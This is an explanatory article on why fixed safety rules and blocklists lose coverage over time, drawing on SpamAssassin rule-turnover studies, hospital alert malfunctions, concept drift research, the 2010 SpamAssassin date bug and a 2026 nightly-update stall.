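# How static safety rules and blocklists lose coverage as language and usage change

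## What a list-based safety rule is and how it can lose coverage

Many safety systems use *enumerated rules*, which act only on items or conditions listed in advance, whether words, patterns, codes or numerical thresholds. Email filters search for phrases typical of spam, chat platforms hide messages that contain banned words, and hospital record systems warn a doctor when a prescription matches a listed code. A message or patient that matches nothing on the list does not trigger the rule, however serious the case. The rule may run unchanged for years while people change how they write and work. It can then miss more of the cases it was meant to catch, or flag more of the wrong ones.

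### Three examples

The simplest list-based rule is a banned word. The chat service Discord, for example, lets the people who run its communities turn on ready-made word lists or add their own, then checks each message against them. A *blocklist* is a list that a system uses to block, hide or flag whatever matches it.

A spam pattern can match several strings at once. SpamAssassin, a free email filter, adds points to a message's spam score for every pattern the message matches. Kettler's *Writing and Testing New Rules*, a guide for SpamAssassin users, starts with a pattern that searches for the letters "test" and adds 0.1 points. The pattern also matches "testing" and "attest" unless its author marks where the word must begin and end. Such patterns are written as regular expressions, which Discord describes as "a bunch of keywords all packed into one"; a single pattern can stand in for fifty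 spellings of "free Nitro", a common scam offer. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* explains that each blocklist item can be either an exact match or a pattern. Both kinds of rule catch only the variations their author described.

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital alert for carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug whose level in the blood doctors need to check. The alert is for patients who have had a prescription for at least 365 days and no blood-level test in the last 365. The software recognises the drug by searching the patient's medication list for one of several codes, so the rule combines a list of codes with two time thresholds.

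### Coverage, misses and false positives

Suppose that 10,000 messages pass through a filter in a week and that 1,000 of them are harmful.

| | Rule blocks the message | Rule lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 50 (false positives) | 8,950 | 9,000 |

*Coverage* is the share of the cases a rule should catch that it actually catches. Here it is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Machine-learning researchers call this recall. A *miss*, or false negative, is a case the rule should have caught but didn't, and a *false positive* is a case it caught by mistake. The false-positive rate here is 50 out of 9,000 harmless messages, or about 0.6%.

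Which error matters more depends on the setting. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett considers a false positive usually far worse for email, because a miss leaves one irritating message in the inbox, while a false positive may destroy an important one without trace. In a hospital, a miss can leave a patient without a needed test. Wright and colleagues also report that hospital staff are much more likely to notice an alert that should not have appeared than the absence of one that should have.

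A list-based rule *decays* when its coverage or false-positive rate worsens over time while the rule stays the same. If coverage drops because an administrator deletes half the words on a blocklist, that is not decay, because the rule changed.

### What makes a fixed rule decay

A list-based rule's coverage is P(match | harmful), the probability that it matches a harmful case, and its false-positive rate is P(match | harmless). If the list stays fixed, coverage can change only if harmful cases change in ways that affect whether they match, and the false-positive rate can change only if harmless cases do.

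Research on data that change over time distinguishes two ways a list can lose coverage. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses X for the observable features of a case and y for its correct label. A change in p(X), the frequency of the features, is called "virtual drift", and a new slang term can cause it. A change in p(y|X), the label that goes with given features, is called "real drift". This happens when an old word turns into an insult.

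The causes of lost coverage also differ by motive. *Evasion* is a deliberate change of wording or form to avoid a rule. *Drift*, in the narrower sense that matters for lists, is a change in language, codes or practice that nobody made to avoid the rule. Technical papers often call both "concept drift".

| Cause of decay | Usual error | Usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| People evade the rule | Misses | Gradual, or sudden once a trick spreads |
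| New words or codes appear | Mostly misses | Gradual for words, sudden for codes |
| A listed item gains or loses a meaning | Mostly false positives | Gradual for words, sudden for a new use of a drug |
| The mix of cases changes | Either | Gradual, sudden or seasonal |
| The system that feeds the rule changes | Either | Sudden |

A blocklist loses coverage when people change their wording to evade it. Early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", and simple filters caught it. When filters began to scan message bodies for words like "viagra", Fawcett recounts, senders put stray punctuation or invisible formatting code inside the words. A person can still read "v.ia.g.ra", but a list that holds only the ordinary spelling won't match it. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) gives three marks of such evasion: only the malicious cases change, they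 change in response to the filter in use, and the purpose is to defeat it. Evasion should therefore lower coverage but leave the false-positive rate about the same, because ordinary correspondents don't change how they write. That rate may rise later if a maintainer broadens the rule to catch the odd spellings.

**New words and codes.** A *lexicon* is a list of words or phrases that signal a kind of content. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) notes that lexicons of hateful language go out of date as people coin new slurs. People often coin words without intending to evade a rule. "Long covid", an example in *Hatevolution* (2025), entered English because there was a new condition to name, so no list of medical terms from 2018 could have included it.

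Lists of codes lose coverage in the same way, but faster. When regulators approved Equetro, a new brand of carbamazepine, one medical centre added it to the drug dictionary so that doctors could order it, but not to the alert that reminded them to check blood levels. Doctors kept getting reminders for patients on other brands, but not for patients on Equetro. The opposite error occurs when the laboratory changes the code for the blood test. The alert then fails to detect the result, and doctors keep getting reminders to order a test the patient has already had. The effect of a missing item depends on whether the item would have triggered the rule or switched it off.

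Words can change meaning. *Hatevolution* also gives the example of "ice", which some writers now use for petrol and diesel vehicles. A list produces false positives when a listed word gains a harmless sense like this or loses its offensive one, and it produces misses when an unlisted word gains a harmful sense. Some words are ambiguous from the start, and Kettler warns that phrases chosen to catch pornographic spam often match messages about health.

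A drug on a list can also gain a second use. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe an alert for smokers who were not receiving a drug to help them quit. The list of such drugs included varenicline, which the US regulator had approved as a stop-smoking pill in 2006. In 2021 it approved a nasal spray with the same ingredient for dry eyes. The list identified drugs by ingredient, so it automatically included the spray. Because any drug on the list switched the alert off, the alert did not fire for smokers who were using the spray only for their eyes. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* also includes changes in clinical recommendations, workflows and hospital policies among the causes of faulty alerts.

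Coverage can fall when the mix of messages changes, even if every word keeps its spelling and meaning. Suppose the 1,000 harmful messages in the table consist of 800 advertisements for fake medicines, of which the list catches 95%, and 200 investment frauds, of which it catches 70%. The list then catches 760 plus 140, or 900. If the proportions reverse, it catches 190 plus 560, or 750, and coverage drops from 90% to 75%. The share of harmless messages it wrongly catches can change in the same way. SpamAssassin's developers tune its standard rules on a fairly generic sample of mail, and Kettler cautions that a network whose mail looks very different may get many errors of both kinds.

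A change in the overall share of harmful messages leaves coverage and the false-positive rate alone, so it is not decay in the strict sense, but users will notice it. Suppose harmful messages fall from 1,000 to 100 in every 10,000, with both rates unchanged. The filter then catches 90 harmful messages and blocks 55 harmless ones, so the share of blocked messages that are harmless rises from about 5% to 38%. In one real case that Fawcett cites, a user's daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month.

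A rule relies on data from other software, so it can fail when that software changes, even if language and medical practice do not. The faulty alerts that Wright, Ai and colleagues collected included rules that misfired after a record system began storing patients' weights in kilograms instead of pounds. Another alert suggested aspirin for heart patients who were not yet taking it or a similar drug. It used an outside service to classify drugs. After maintenance, that service returned "false" for every query, so the alert appeared for all heart patients, including those already on aspirin.

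*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* defines the width of a drift as the distance between its start and end points. A sudden drift has a width of zero. In a gradual drift, the old and new forms coexist while the new one becomes more common. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes this from incremental drift, which passes through intermediate forms with no clear boundary, as when payment fraudsters move little by little from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots. It also describes recurrent drift, in which an old form returns after an absence. Spam drifts in several of these ways at once. Advertisements for playing cards of "Iraq's Most Wanted" flooded inboxes in April 2003 and soon faded, while the word "christmas" surges late in the year. A maintainer who deletes a seasonal term in March because it no longer matches anything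 will probably need it again in December.

### Why people use lists anyway

Lists can fail in many ways, but they are popular in large part because they take little effort and computing power. Anyone who can type a word can write a rule, without gathering examples or training a model, and a computer can compare a message with thousands of terms almost instantly. Microsoft's blocklist service for software developers holds up to 10,000 terms, and an edit usually takes effect within five minutes.

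Lists are also easy to inspect. When a message matches, Microsoft's service returns the name of the list and the exact term, so a moderator who sees that "bleed" blocked a question about first aid knows what to change. In *Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!*, Chiticariu, Li and Reiss (2013) defended rules on these grounds when most academic researchers had moved on to machine learning. They argued that businesses using software to extract names and facts from text valued rules because staff could understand them, trace an error to its cause and fix it. If a client no longer wanted "Dr" or "Mrs" in front of names, an engineer could remove a few rules, whereas a trained model would need complete retraining. They conceded that writing rules takes tedious manual work.

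Writing rules is also the most common way for users of social platforms to build their own filters, according to *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports that rules give users control and transparency, but that users often struggle to write rules that account for context.

A fixed list is also predictable. The same message gets the same result today and in five years, which helps anyone who has to test a system or justify its decisions. But it doesn't adjust when usage changes, so someone has to notice the change and update the list.

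### How a trained classifier differs

The main alternative is a *classifier*, a model trained on labelled examples to sort texts or cases into classes. People label a large number of messages as harmful or harmless, and a learning program adjusts the model's numerical weights until its output matches most of those labels, without anyone listing which words count. Because the model uses many features of a message together, it can flag a threat that contains no banned word, and it has some chance of distinguishing a violent use of "bleed" from a medical one. But its decisions are harder to explain, and correcting a mistake usually requires new labelled examples and retraining.

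A classifier also has learned nothing from events after the date of its training data, though unlike an exact list, it may cope with a new phrase that resembles old ones. Wang and colleagues point out that a political event can start discussions that did not exist when a user built a filter. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* gives the example of medical models trained on diagnosis codes from before the coronavirus pandemic, which performed worse from 2020 onwards as new codes arrived and the relationships between codes changed. People also try to evade classifiers. Once spammers knew that filters weighed the words in a message statistically, they padded their messages with common English words.

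The cases cover email spam first, then hashtags, coded words and hate speech on social platforms, then hospital alerts and clinical scores, and finally AI assistants.

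## Six versions of the SpamAssassin filter tested on twelve years of spam

SpamAssassin's developers publish their rules and keep old versions of the filter available for download. A researcher can therefore run the 2002 version on spam from 2009 and count the messages it misses. A Brazilian team did this in 2010 with six versions and 2.2 million messages. Its results are now dated, since they describe email from 1998 to 2010 and the project now tests its rules every night.

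### How SpamAssassin scores a message

SpamAssassin compares each message with several hundred rules. Most are regular expressions that search the body of the message or its headers, the lines of technical information that travel with it. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, give the example of a rule for misspellings of "Viagra":

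`/V(?:agira|igara|iaggra|iaegra)/i`

The pattern matches a V followed by any of the four endings, in upper or lower case. It matches "Vagira" and "Viaggra" but not "V1agra". It also doesn't match the correct spelling, so the rule adds no points to a pharmacist's email about the drug.

The filter marks a message as spam if the points from its matched rules total more than a threshold, usually 5.0. Suppose a message matches rules worth 2.4, 1.9 and 1.2 points, for a total of 5.5. If the sender fixes the flaw that earned the 1.2 points, the total drops to 4.3 and the message reaches the inbox, although it still matches the other two rules. Losing one rule matters less for messages far above the threshold. Irwin and Friedman (2008) found in *Spam Construction Trends* that the average spam message in their collection matched about nine of SpamAssassin's tests, so many messages could probably lose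 one match and still be marked as spam.

### Rule turnover from 2002 to 2009

Guerra's team chose six of the 25 versions that the project released between 2002 and 2010. The messages came from the Spam Archive, a collection of mail sent to spam traps, which are addresses that exist only to attract spam. The team ran every version on every message, using only the rules about content. It switched off the checks against outside blocklists because those lists had changed over the years and old copies were not always available. The complete filter would probably have caught more spam.

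| Release | Date | Rules | New rules | Rules dropped from the previous release studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 | October 2002 | 655 | – | – |
| 2.6.4 | July 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 of 655 (53%) |
| 3.0.0 | June 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 of 591 (53%) |
| 3.1.0 | June 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 of 463 (26%) |
| 3.2.0 | January 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| 3.3.0 | June 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 of 636 (40%) |

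In the nine months after October 2002, SpamAssassin's developers dropped more than half of its rules. Guerra and colleagues take this as evidence that many rules no longer matched what spammers did. But developers may also drop a rule because it catches legitimate mail or because a newer rule does the same job, so the number dropped measures lost coverage only indirectly.

### How the rules performed after release

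The team measured performance over time in two ways. It first counted how many of each release's new rules the average message matched. For five of the six versions, this number peaked in the year of release and then fell. The exception was the June 2009 version, for which the archive had only eight months of later spam. The rules from 2002 lost matches more slowly than the others.

The second measure was which of the six releases matched the most rules in each message, this time counting every rule in each release. On this measure, all the releases except the oldest did best on spam from the year before they came out. The release of January 2007 was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. The measure is relative, so a release can lose its lead because a later one has better rules, even if it catches as much spam as before.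 The timing is unsurprising, because developers who publish a filter in January have to write it using the previous year's spam.

Old rules remained useful for some messages. The newest release worked best on about 60% of the spam from early 2010, and older releases worked better on the rest. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders still used old bulk-mail software or still believed that the old tricks worked.

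### Techniques that died out and techniques that persisted

In 2006, Pu and Webb used a single SpamAssassin release to track individual spam techniques over time. They called a technique extinct if its share of spam fell to or near zero, and co-existing if spammers kept using it even though filters could detect it. Guerra and colleagues looked for both patterns by comparing how common each technique was before and after the release of the rule against it.

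| Technique | Release with the rule | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid imitation of an Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| HTML only, with no plain text | 2003 | 28% | 18% |
| Sending computer identifies itself by four numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |

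Most spam techniques became less common after a rule against them appeared. The team lists HTML-only mail among the extinct techniques, although it still made up 18% of spam. Illegal characters in subject lines became more common after 2003 and declined only after 2008.

Pu and Webb classed 48% of the 495 tests they followed as extinct and 13% as co-existing. The rest fluctuated too much for either label. Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and got 51% and 31%. The two studies are hard to compare because they used different versions of SpamAssassin and Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria. Irwin and Friedman's criteria inflate the number of extinctions. A test with no match in the final month could not count as co-existing, and their collection averaged only 3,385 messages a month. A trick that appears in one message in 5,000 would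 be absent from about half of months that size.

### Four groups of spam

The strongest evidence about coverage comes from comparing whole messages. Guerra and colleagues recorded which of the six releases gave each message enough points to count as spam. They then used a clustering program to sort the messages into four groups with similar records. The bottom row of this table is the average of the four groups, weighted by size.

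| Group | Share of archive | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly caught by every release | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Mostly caught from 2007 | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Mostly caught only in 2009 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly missed by every release | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| All spam | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

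The researchers think the largest group is "classical" spam, which uses undisguised words like "Viagra" and "pill". By 2010 it had shrunk to about 20% of spam, while the second group had grown to almost 50%. If the detection rates within each group stayed the same, the 2002 release would have caught only about 20% of 2010 spam, and the 2009 release at least two-thirds.

The second group had become the most common kind of spam around 2004, but the June 2005 release caught only 22% of it. Content rules therefore missed most of this spam for more than a year, until the January 2007 release caught nearly all of it. The third group made up less than 10% of spam every year until 2007, and the 2009 release was the first to catch it reliably. Guerra and colleagues infer that SpamAssassin's developers concentrated on kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total.

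The fourth group, which was common before 2002 and then nearly vanished, shows the drawback of that policy. The 2007 release still caught a third of these messages, but the 2009 release caught none, just as they were becoming slightly more common again. The team proposes combining old and new filters to catch such messages. Running the filters side by side can also give early warning that one is becoming less effective.

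These figures don't measure false positives, because the archive contains only spam. A rule that matched every email would look perfect on this archive. The study therefore can't show whether the 2009 release flagged more or less legitimate mail than the 2002 release.

### Did the filter cause the decline?

Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers notice when a filter detects their tactics and then use those tactics less. That may well be true, but the results would look similar even if spammers had ignored SpamAssassin. Developers write rules for whatever tactics are common at the time, and a tactic that is unusually common one year will often be less common the next.

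Suppose that each spam trick has a one-in-five chance of being in fashion each year, independently of other years. A trick appears in 10% of spam when it is in fashion and in 1% when it isn't. Developers write rules for the tricks that are in fashion this year, so each new rule first matches 10% of spam. Next year, each rule's expected share is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. The rules lose 72% of their matches in a year through regression to the mean, even though nobody has tried to evade them.

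The lists of extinct and persistent techniques fit this explanation. The ten techniques with the largest declines appeared in 11% to 28% of spam before their rules came out, while the ten with the largest increases appeared in 1% to 3%. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a technique found in 2% of spam cannot fall by ten percentage points.

Timing can help separate the two explanations. Spammers often hid words inside HTML code in 2003, and Pu and Webb attributed the later decline of this trick to filters. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin first included rules against it in June 2004, and took this as support for Pu and Webb. But by Pu and Webb's account, the decline had started at the end of 2003, about half a year earlier, so the release itself could not have started it. Other filters could have caused the decline, or spammers could have seen SpamAssassin's rules during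 development.

Some spammers did react to filters. At a 2004 conference, Geoff Hulten of Microsoft compared two samples of Hotmail spam taken about a year apart, according to notes on the wiki of Apache, the foundation that hosts SpamAssassin. The average message used 1.33 evasion tricks in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004. One trick, adding harmless web links, was absent in the 2003 sample and appeared in 10% of spam in the 2004 sample. The notes describe this as an attack on SURBL, a blocklist of web addresses that appear in spam.

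So evasion probably explains part of the decline that Guerra's team measured, but the study can't show how much. To find out, researchers would need to track, over the same years, similar spam techniques for which nobody had written a rule.

### Does publishing a rule speed its decay?

The answer matters to developers deciding whether to publish their rules. Secrecy might keep the rules effective for longer if spammers read published rules and adapt, but it gains little if spam tricks mostly fade on their own.

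Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer, examined one public rule in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005). The rule matches a certain format of MIME boundary, a line that mail software inserts between the parts of a message. A contributor proposed it on 15 May 2004, and it entered the project's public code the next day. The developers released it to ordinary users in mid-September. Mason counted its matches in mail that arrived between January 2004 and May 2005.

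The rule should have lost matches from late May if spammers had been watching the public code, or after September if they reacted only to releases. It stayed about as effective during its four months in the public code and declined only slowly after the release. It still matched a good portion of spam in May 2005. Over the whole collection, it matched 17.46% of spam and no legitimate mail.

Mason suspected that many spammers used pirated bulk-mail programs and couldn't get updates. He also thought that SpamAssassin was a less attractive target than the filters of AOL, then a large internet provider. This rule isn't typical, because Mason chose it to show that some very successful rules can last. Rules about wording may well decay faster, since anyone can retype "Viaggra" in a new way, while a spammer needs different software to change a MIME boundary.

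SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* defends the project's decision to publish its rules. It concedes that some spammers monitor the rules, especially gangs that run phishing scams, which trick people into revealing passwords or sending money, but many others don't. One rule matches the phrase "My Wife, Jody", which appears in chain letters from the 1990s, and new spam still matched it years later because people copied the letters word for word. Publishing a rule also lets outsiders test it on their own mail, which often reveals weaknesses its author missed.

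Secrecy didn't always work either. AOL had a secret system that recognised copies of the same spam message, and spammers began adding random text to make each copy different. SpamAssassin's developers first assumed that the target was open-source filters that worked in a similar way. Then they saw in the documentation for one bulk-mail program that the feature was meant to evade AOL's system. The developers suspect that spammers worked out the system by trial and error, sending test messages to AOL accounts. The case shows that a determined spammer can defeat a secret filter, but not whether publishing the filter would have helped spammers do it sooner.

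### How quickly spam changed

Terry Sullivan tested the common belief that spam changes rapidly by studying about 2,500 spam messages from a period of two and a half years. Sullivan's *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), written for the Anti-Spam Research Group, reported that the spam had changed "*very* slowly". Sullivan called the pattern "punctuated equilibrium", meaning long stable periods with occasional bursts of change.

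Guerra and colleagues summarise a fuller analysis that Sullivan presented in 2004. Sullivan recorded which SpamAssassin rules each message matched, then used principal component analysis to condense these many related features into a few combined ones. Two combined features preserved 86% of the information. The one that preserved 70% stayed stable over time, while the other, which preserved 16%, changed.

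These percentages describe how messages differ from one another, so a filter wouldn't necessarily keep catching 70% or 86% of spam. Skip Montanaro raised this problem on the mailing list of SpamBayes, another spam filter, and Juntunen (2004), who had supplied the messages, agreed. Filtering on the most common characteristic in the collection alone, HTML with no other parts, would have stopped only about 37% of the spam.

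Sullivan's method also tends to make spam look more stable than it is. It can't detect a new trick if SpamAssassin has no rule for it, and Sullivan had only rules written by 2004. Guerra's team had rules from as late as 2009, so it could recognise tricks that earlier filters had missed.

Both findings can be right, because spam may keep most of its features for years while its senders change the few that push it over the threshold. In the example with 5.5 points, the message got past the filter after losing one of its three matches.

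### Spam written by language models

Spammers can now ask a language model to reword a message, and the result may contain none of the misspellings or stock phrases on a blocklist. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports an estimate by the security company Barracuda and two universities that AI generates about half of all spam. According to Columbia Engineering, lead author Hao said that attackers mainly use AI to fix typing and grammar errors, which makes spam harder to detect. Co-author Asaf Cidon was less worried, as long as the messages remain text. The estimate can't show whether AI helps spam evade detection, because the researchers worked with malicious emails that Barracuda had already detected.

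In an early experiment, *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (Josten and Weis, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword messages that SpamAssassin had caught. SpamAssassin then missed 9.4% of the reworded messages when they kept their full headers, and 73.7% when they had only minimal ones. The second figure is based on 137 messages, and Josten and Weis warn that their spam was almost 20 years old. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Bisztray and Gruschka, 2025) cites another test in which rewording also substantially reduced detection by Gmail's filter and Proofpoint, a commercial filter.

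In *SoK*, a larger comparison, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) rated ten phishing detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines misses and false positives in one number. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. A filter that caught 900 of 1,000 harmful messages and wrongly blocked 50 of 9,000 harmless ones would score about 0.92.

SpamAssassin scored 0.45 on text by people and 0.31 on text by language models. Rspamd, another open-source filter, scored 0.21 and 0.19. Nine of the ten detectors did worse on the language models' text. The problem is not specific to rules, because the best detector, a trained classifier called SecureNet, also dropped, from 0.78 to 0.53. Chen and colleagues caution that the gap may partly reflect other differences between the human and machine texts, which came from different collections.

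Two of their experiments control for this better. One compared three ways of rewording the same 1,600 phishing messages, and SpamAssassin's score ranged from 0.23 to 0.43 depending on the method. In the other, six language models wrote phishing messages under the same procedure, and the score ranged from 0.10 to 0.36. A filter that works well on one model's messages may therefore work badly on another's.

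The benchmark used text-focused detectors and lacked some of the signals a working mail service has. Josten and Weis's results suggest that these signals matter, since far fewer reworded messages escaped SpamAssassin when it could also examine their full headers.

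## How SpamAssassin's rules are kept current, and two times the process failed

Early on, SpamAssassin delivered new rules only with new versions of the software, which Apache notes could take many months. In Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*, planning notes from about 2005, the developers wrote that "rules lose their effectiveness too quickly" for such a slow schedule, so they separated the rules from the program. A tool called sa-update now downloads the rules and scores, and a nightly process on the project's server determines what each download contains.

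### The nightly cycle

A new rule starts in a developer's "sandbox", a directory for rules that are still on trial. Each day, volunteers' computers fetch the latest development version of SpamAssassin and run it on the volunteers' recent mail. They upload a log with one line per message, listing the rules it matched. Apache SpamAssassin's *Nightly Mass-Check Runs* explains that the mail itself stays with the volunteer. Apache SpamAssassin's *Cleaning a Mail Corpus* requires recipients to first sort their mail by hand into spam and legitimate messages, because tests on mail sorted by a spam filter would repeat that filter's mistakes.

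Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule Promotion and the sa-update Backend* describes a script that runs at 08:30 UTC, reads the previous day's accuracy figures and chooses the rules to publish. Originally, a rule had to match more than 0.25% of spam and less than 1% of legitimate mail, and have an S/O ratio of at least 0.95. The ratio is *s* / (*s* + *h*), where *s* is the share of spam the rule matches and *h* is the share of legitimate mail it matches. A rule that matches 8.77% of spam and 0.21% of legitimate mail has a ratio of 0.977 and passes. The ratio limit is very strict for rare rules, since one that matches just over 0.25% of spam can match at most about 0.013% of legitimate mail. Apache SpamAssassin later marked these criteria as out of date, so today's limits may differ.

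In a 2016 version of Apache SpamAssassin's promotion script, a rule must pass on three nights. New rules are exempt so that developers can respond quickly to an outbreak of spam. The script is also supposed to stop if fewer than three volunteers have sent results, but it counts the spaces in a line that includes labels such as "day 1:", so a single volunteer is enough to pass the check.

The same tests remove rules that have decayed. A sandbox rule that no longer meets the criteria drops out of the published set, which Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule Life Cycle* calls "normal attrition." Core rules, which come with the program, are exempt from the criteria, and a developer has to delete them by hand. To help developers spot a decline, the project's testing site shows how often each rule matches messages of different ages, week by week.

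Another job, which starts at 02:25 UTC, calculates scores, builds the update and publishes it. These steps were still running in late November 2025, when the project's server automatically recorded *promotions validated* (2025) and, two days later, *updated scores for revision 1930041* (2025). If a bad update gets out, maintainers can stop further updates and return users to an earlier package.

### Why one new rule can change the other scores

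SpamAssassin adds up points from many rules, so the right score for each rule depends on the others, as Apache SpamAssassin explained in a page it now considers obsolete. Virus scanners, by contrast, can add a signature without changing the others, because each signature identifies a virus by itself.

Suppose an airline's newsletter matches two existing rules, worth 2.0 and 1.8 points. Its total of 3.8 is below the spam threshold of 5.0. If a new rule worth 1.5 points also matches the newsletter, the total rises to 5.3 and the filter marks it as spam. The developers could lower one of the old scores by 0.4, which would bring the newsletter down to 4.9. But a spam message that had scored 5.2 partly because of that old rule would then score 4.8 and get through, unless the new rule matched it too. The scores therefore work best when a program sets them all together, using a large collection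 of real mail.

That took the project about four weeks. One full rescoring used 1,690,967 messages and slowed volunteers' computers for days. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* describes rescoring as labour-intensive and therefore infrequent, with about 15 people supplying the mail.

In the planning notes, Bob Menschel suggested a compromise in which the existing scores would be frozen and only the new rules would be scored. The nightly job does much the same, scoring only rules promoted since the last full rescoring. In the newsletter example, it could give the new rule fewer points, but it couldn't lower the frozen scores. This makes daily updates possible, but an old rule can keep a score that no longer suits it.

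### Whose mail determines the scores

In a 2019 version of Apache SpamAssassin's *generate-new-scores* script, the nightly job accepts spam from the past three months and legitimate mail from the past eight years. The developers wanted a long history of legitimate mail to prevent false positives, and they were also short of messages. According to a comment in the script, they extended the standard window to seven years in 2012 "to try and get a masscheck out the door".

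Old mail can hide a recent rise in false positives. Suppose the legitimate messages are spread evenly over eight years, and a rule matches 2% of those from the past year but none of the older ones. Over the whole collection, it matches only 0.25%.

The tests also represent some users' mail poorly. In August 2009, during a full rescoring, a developer found three rules that wrongly matched 90%, 52% and 44% of legitimate Japanese mail. The scoring program had still given them rather high scores because the test collection contained too little Japanese mail to affect the result. If Japanese messages make up 0.5% of the legitimate mail, a rule that matches 90% of them adds only 0.45 percentage points to its overall false-positive rate. The developer found it very difficult to recruit volunteers who received Japanese, Chinese or Korean mail.

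More volunteers help only if they sort their mail carefully. The 2019 script discards one contributor's logs every night because the mail they had sorted as legitimate seemed to contain a lot of spam.

### The date bug of 1 January 2010

SpamAssassin 3.2 included a rule against messages with dates far in the future. Romero (2010), in *Y2K10 spamassassin bug, 2010 year mails discared as spam*, gives its pattern:

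`/20[1-9][0-9]/`

The pattern matches "20", then any digit from 1 to 9, then any digit, so it covers every year from 2010 to 2099. When version 3.2 came out in 2007, all those years were in the future. On 1 January 2010, the rule began to match practically all new mail. This was drift, since nobody had changed the rule or tried to evade it. Anyone who read the pattern closely could have predicted the date.

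The damage depended on a user's settings. SpamAssassin stores four scores for each rule and applies one based on whether the user has turned on network checks, which consult outside services, and a Bayesian classifier, which learns from sorted mail.

| Checks turned on | Points from the date rule | Further points needed to reach 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.075 | 2.925 |
| Network checks | 3.384 | 1.616 |
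| Bayesian classifier | 3.554 | 1.446 |
| Both | 3.188 | 1.812 |

SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason explained the failure in *SAY2K10 Doh* (2010). The rule added about 3.5 points to every message, which effectively lowered the spam threshold from 5.0 to 1.5. Most legitimate mail scored less than 1.5 on the other rules, so it still reached the inbox. But the false-positive rate was 2% for the first 13 hours of 2010, about 50 times the target in the project's default score file, which is roughly one in 2,500 legitimate messages, or 0.04%.

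Sebenste (2010) posted one such case to a mailing list for users of CentOS, a version of Linux. A genuine message had scored 5.2, with 3.4 points from the date rule and about 1.8 from the only other rule it matched, which penalized subject lines in capitals.

Lee Maguire noticed the fault 14 months before it would take effect, and Mason corrected the development version of SpamAssassin. Mason then forgot to copy the correction to the stable version, which ordinary users were running, and nobody else noticed the omission.

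The nightly tests were unlikely to reveal the mistake because they run the development version, which already had the correction. Even a test of the stable version would have found nothing wrong in 2009, because legitimate mail didn't yet carry dates from 2010. This also helps explain the rule's high score. When the developers prepared version 3.2.0, a program adjusted the scores of 590 rules to suit the mail in the test collection, where a date in 2010 or later was excellent evidence of spam. Adding more old mail would only have made the rule look more reliable, but one made-up message dated 2010 would have exposed the problem.

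Because rules had their own update route, the project could correct the bug within a day of its appearance. O'Shea (2010), in *NOTICE*, told users that a corrected rule had been available since about 19:00 UTC on 1 January. That is 19 hours after midnight UTC, so Mason's 13 hours probably start from midnight in another time zone. A reader commenting on LWN's *Happy New Year from SpamAssassin* (2010) reported at 17:55 UTC that sa-update was still supplying the old rule, and another had the new one by 22:57. Servers that didn't fetch updates kept the faulty rule until someone edited it or set its score to zero.

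The correction changed the pattern to `20[2-9][0-9]`, which would match all current mail starting in 2020. One LWN reader objected that this only delayed the bug by ten years. Mason expected the rule to become obsolete well before then, and thought the developers would probably delete it anyway, since a better-written rule already checked for future dates.

Mason, who worked on SpamAssassin only in spare time, thought that more active developers might have spotted the missing correction. Mason also wanted the scoring program to stop giving so many points to simple rules unless a person had checked them. That might well have helped, since the fault was obvious to a careful reader even though it didn't show up in the test results.

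### The stall of April 2026

On 11 April 2026, the nightly job stopped because it had only 66,682 legitimate messages and required 100,000. Hardin (2026), in *Masscheck Rescore Failure Analysis and Proposed Fix*, traced the shortage to one contributor's scheduling problem and explained why a shortage in one set of tests had blocked all updates.

The job calculates one set of scores for users with network checks and another for users without them. Volunteers test the network rules only on Saturdays, so the job accepts network results up to seven days old, and one bad batch can stop it for a week. From Monday to Saturday, the job calculates the network scores first and quits at the first error, so on those days it never reached the other set, for which volunteers send new results daily. On Sundays it reverses the order, but it still needs both sets before it can publish anything.

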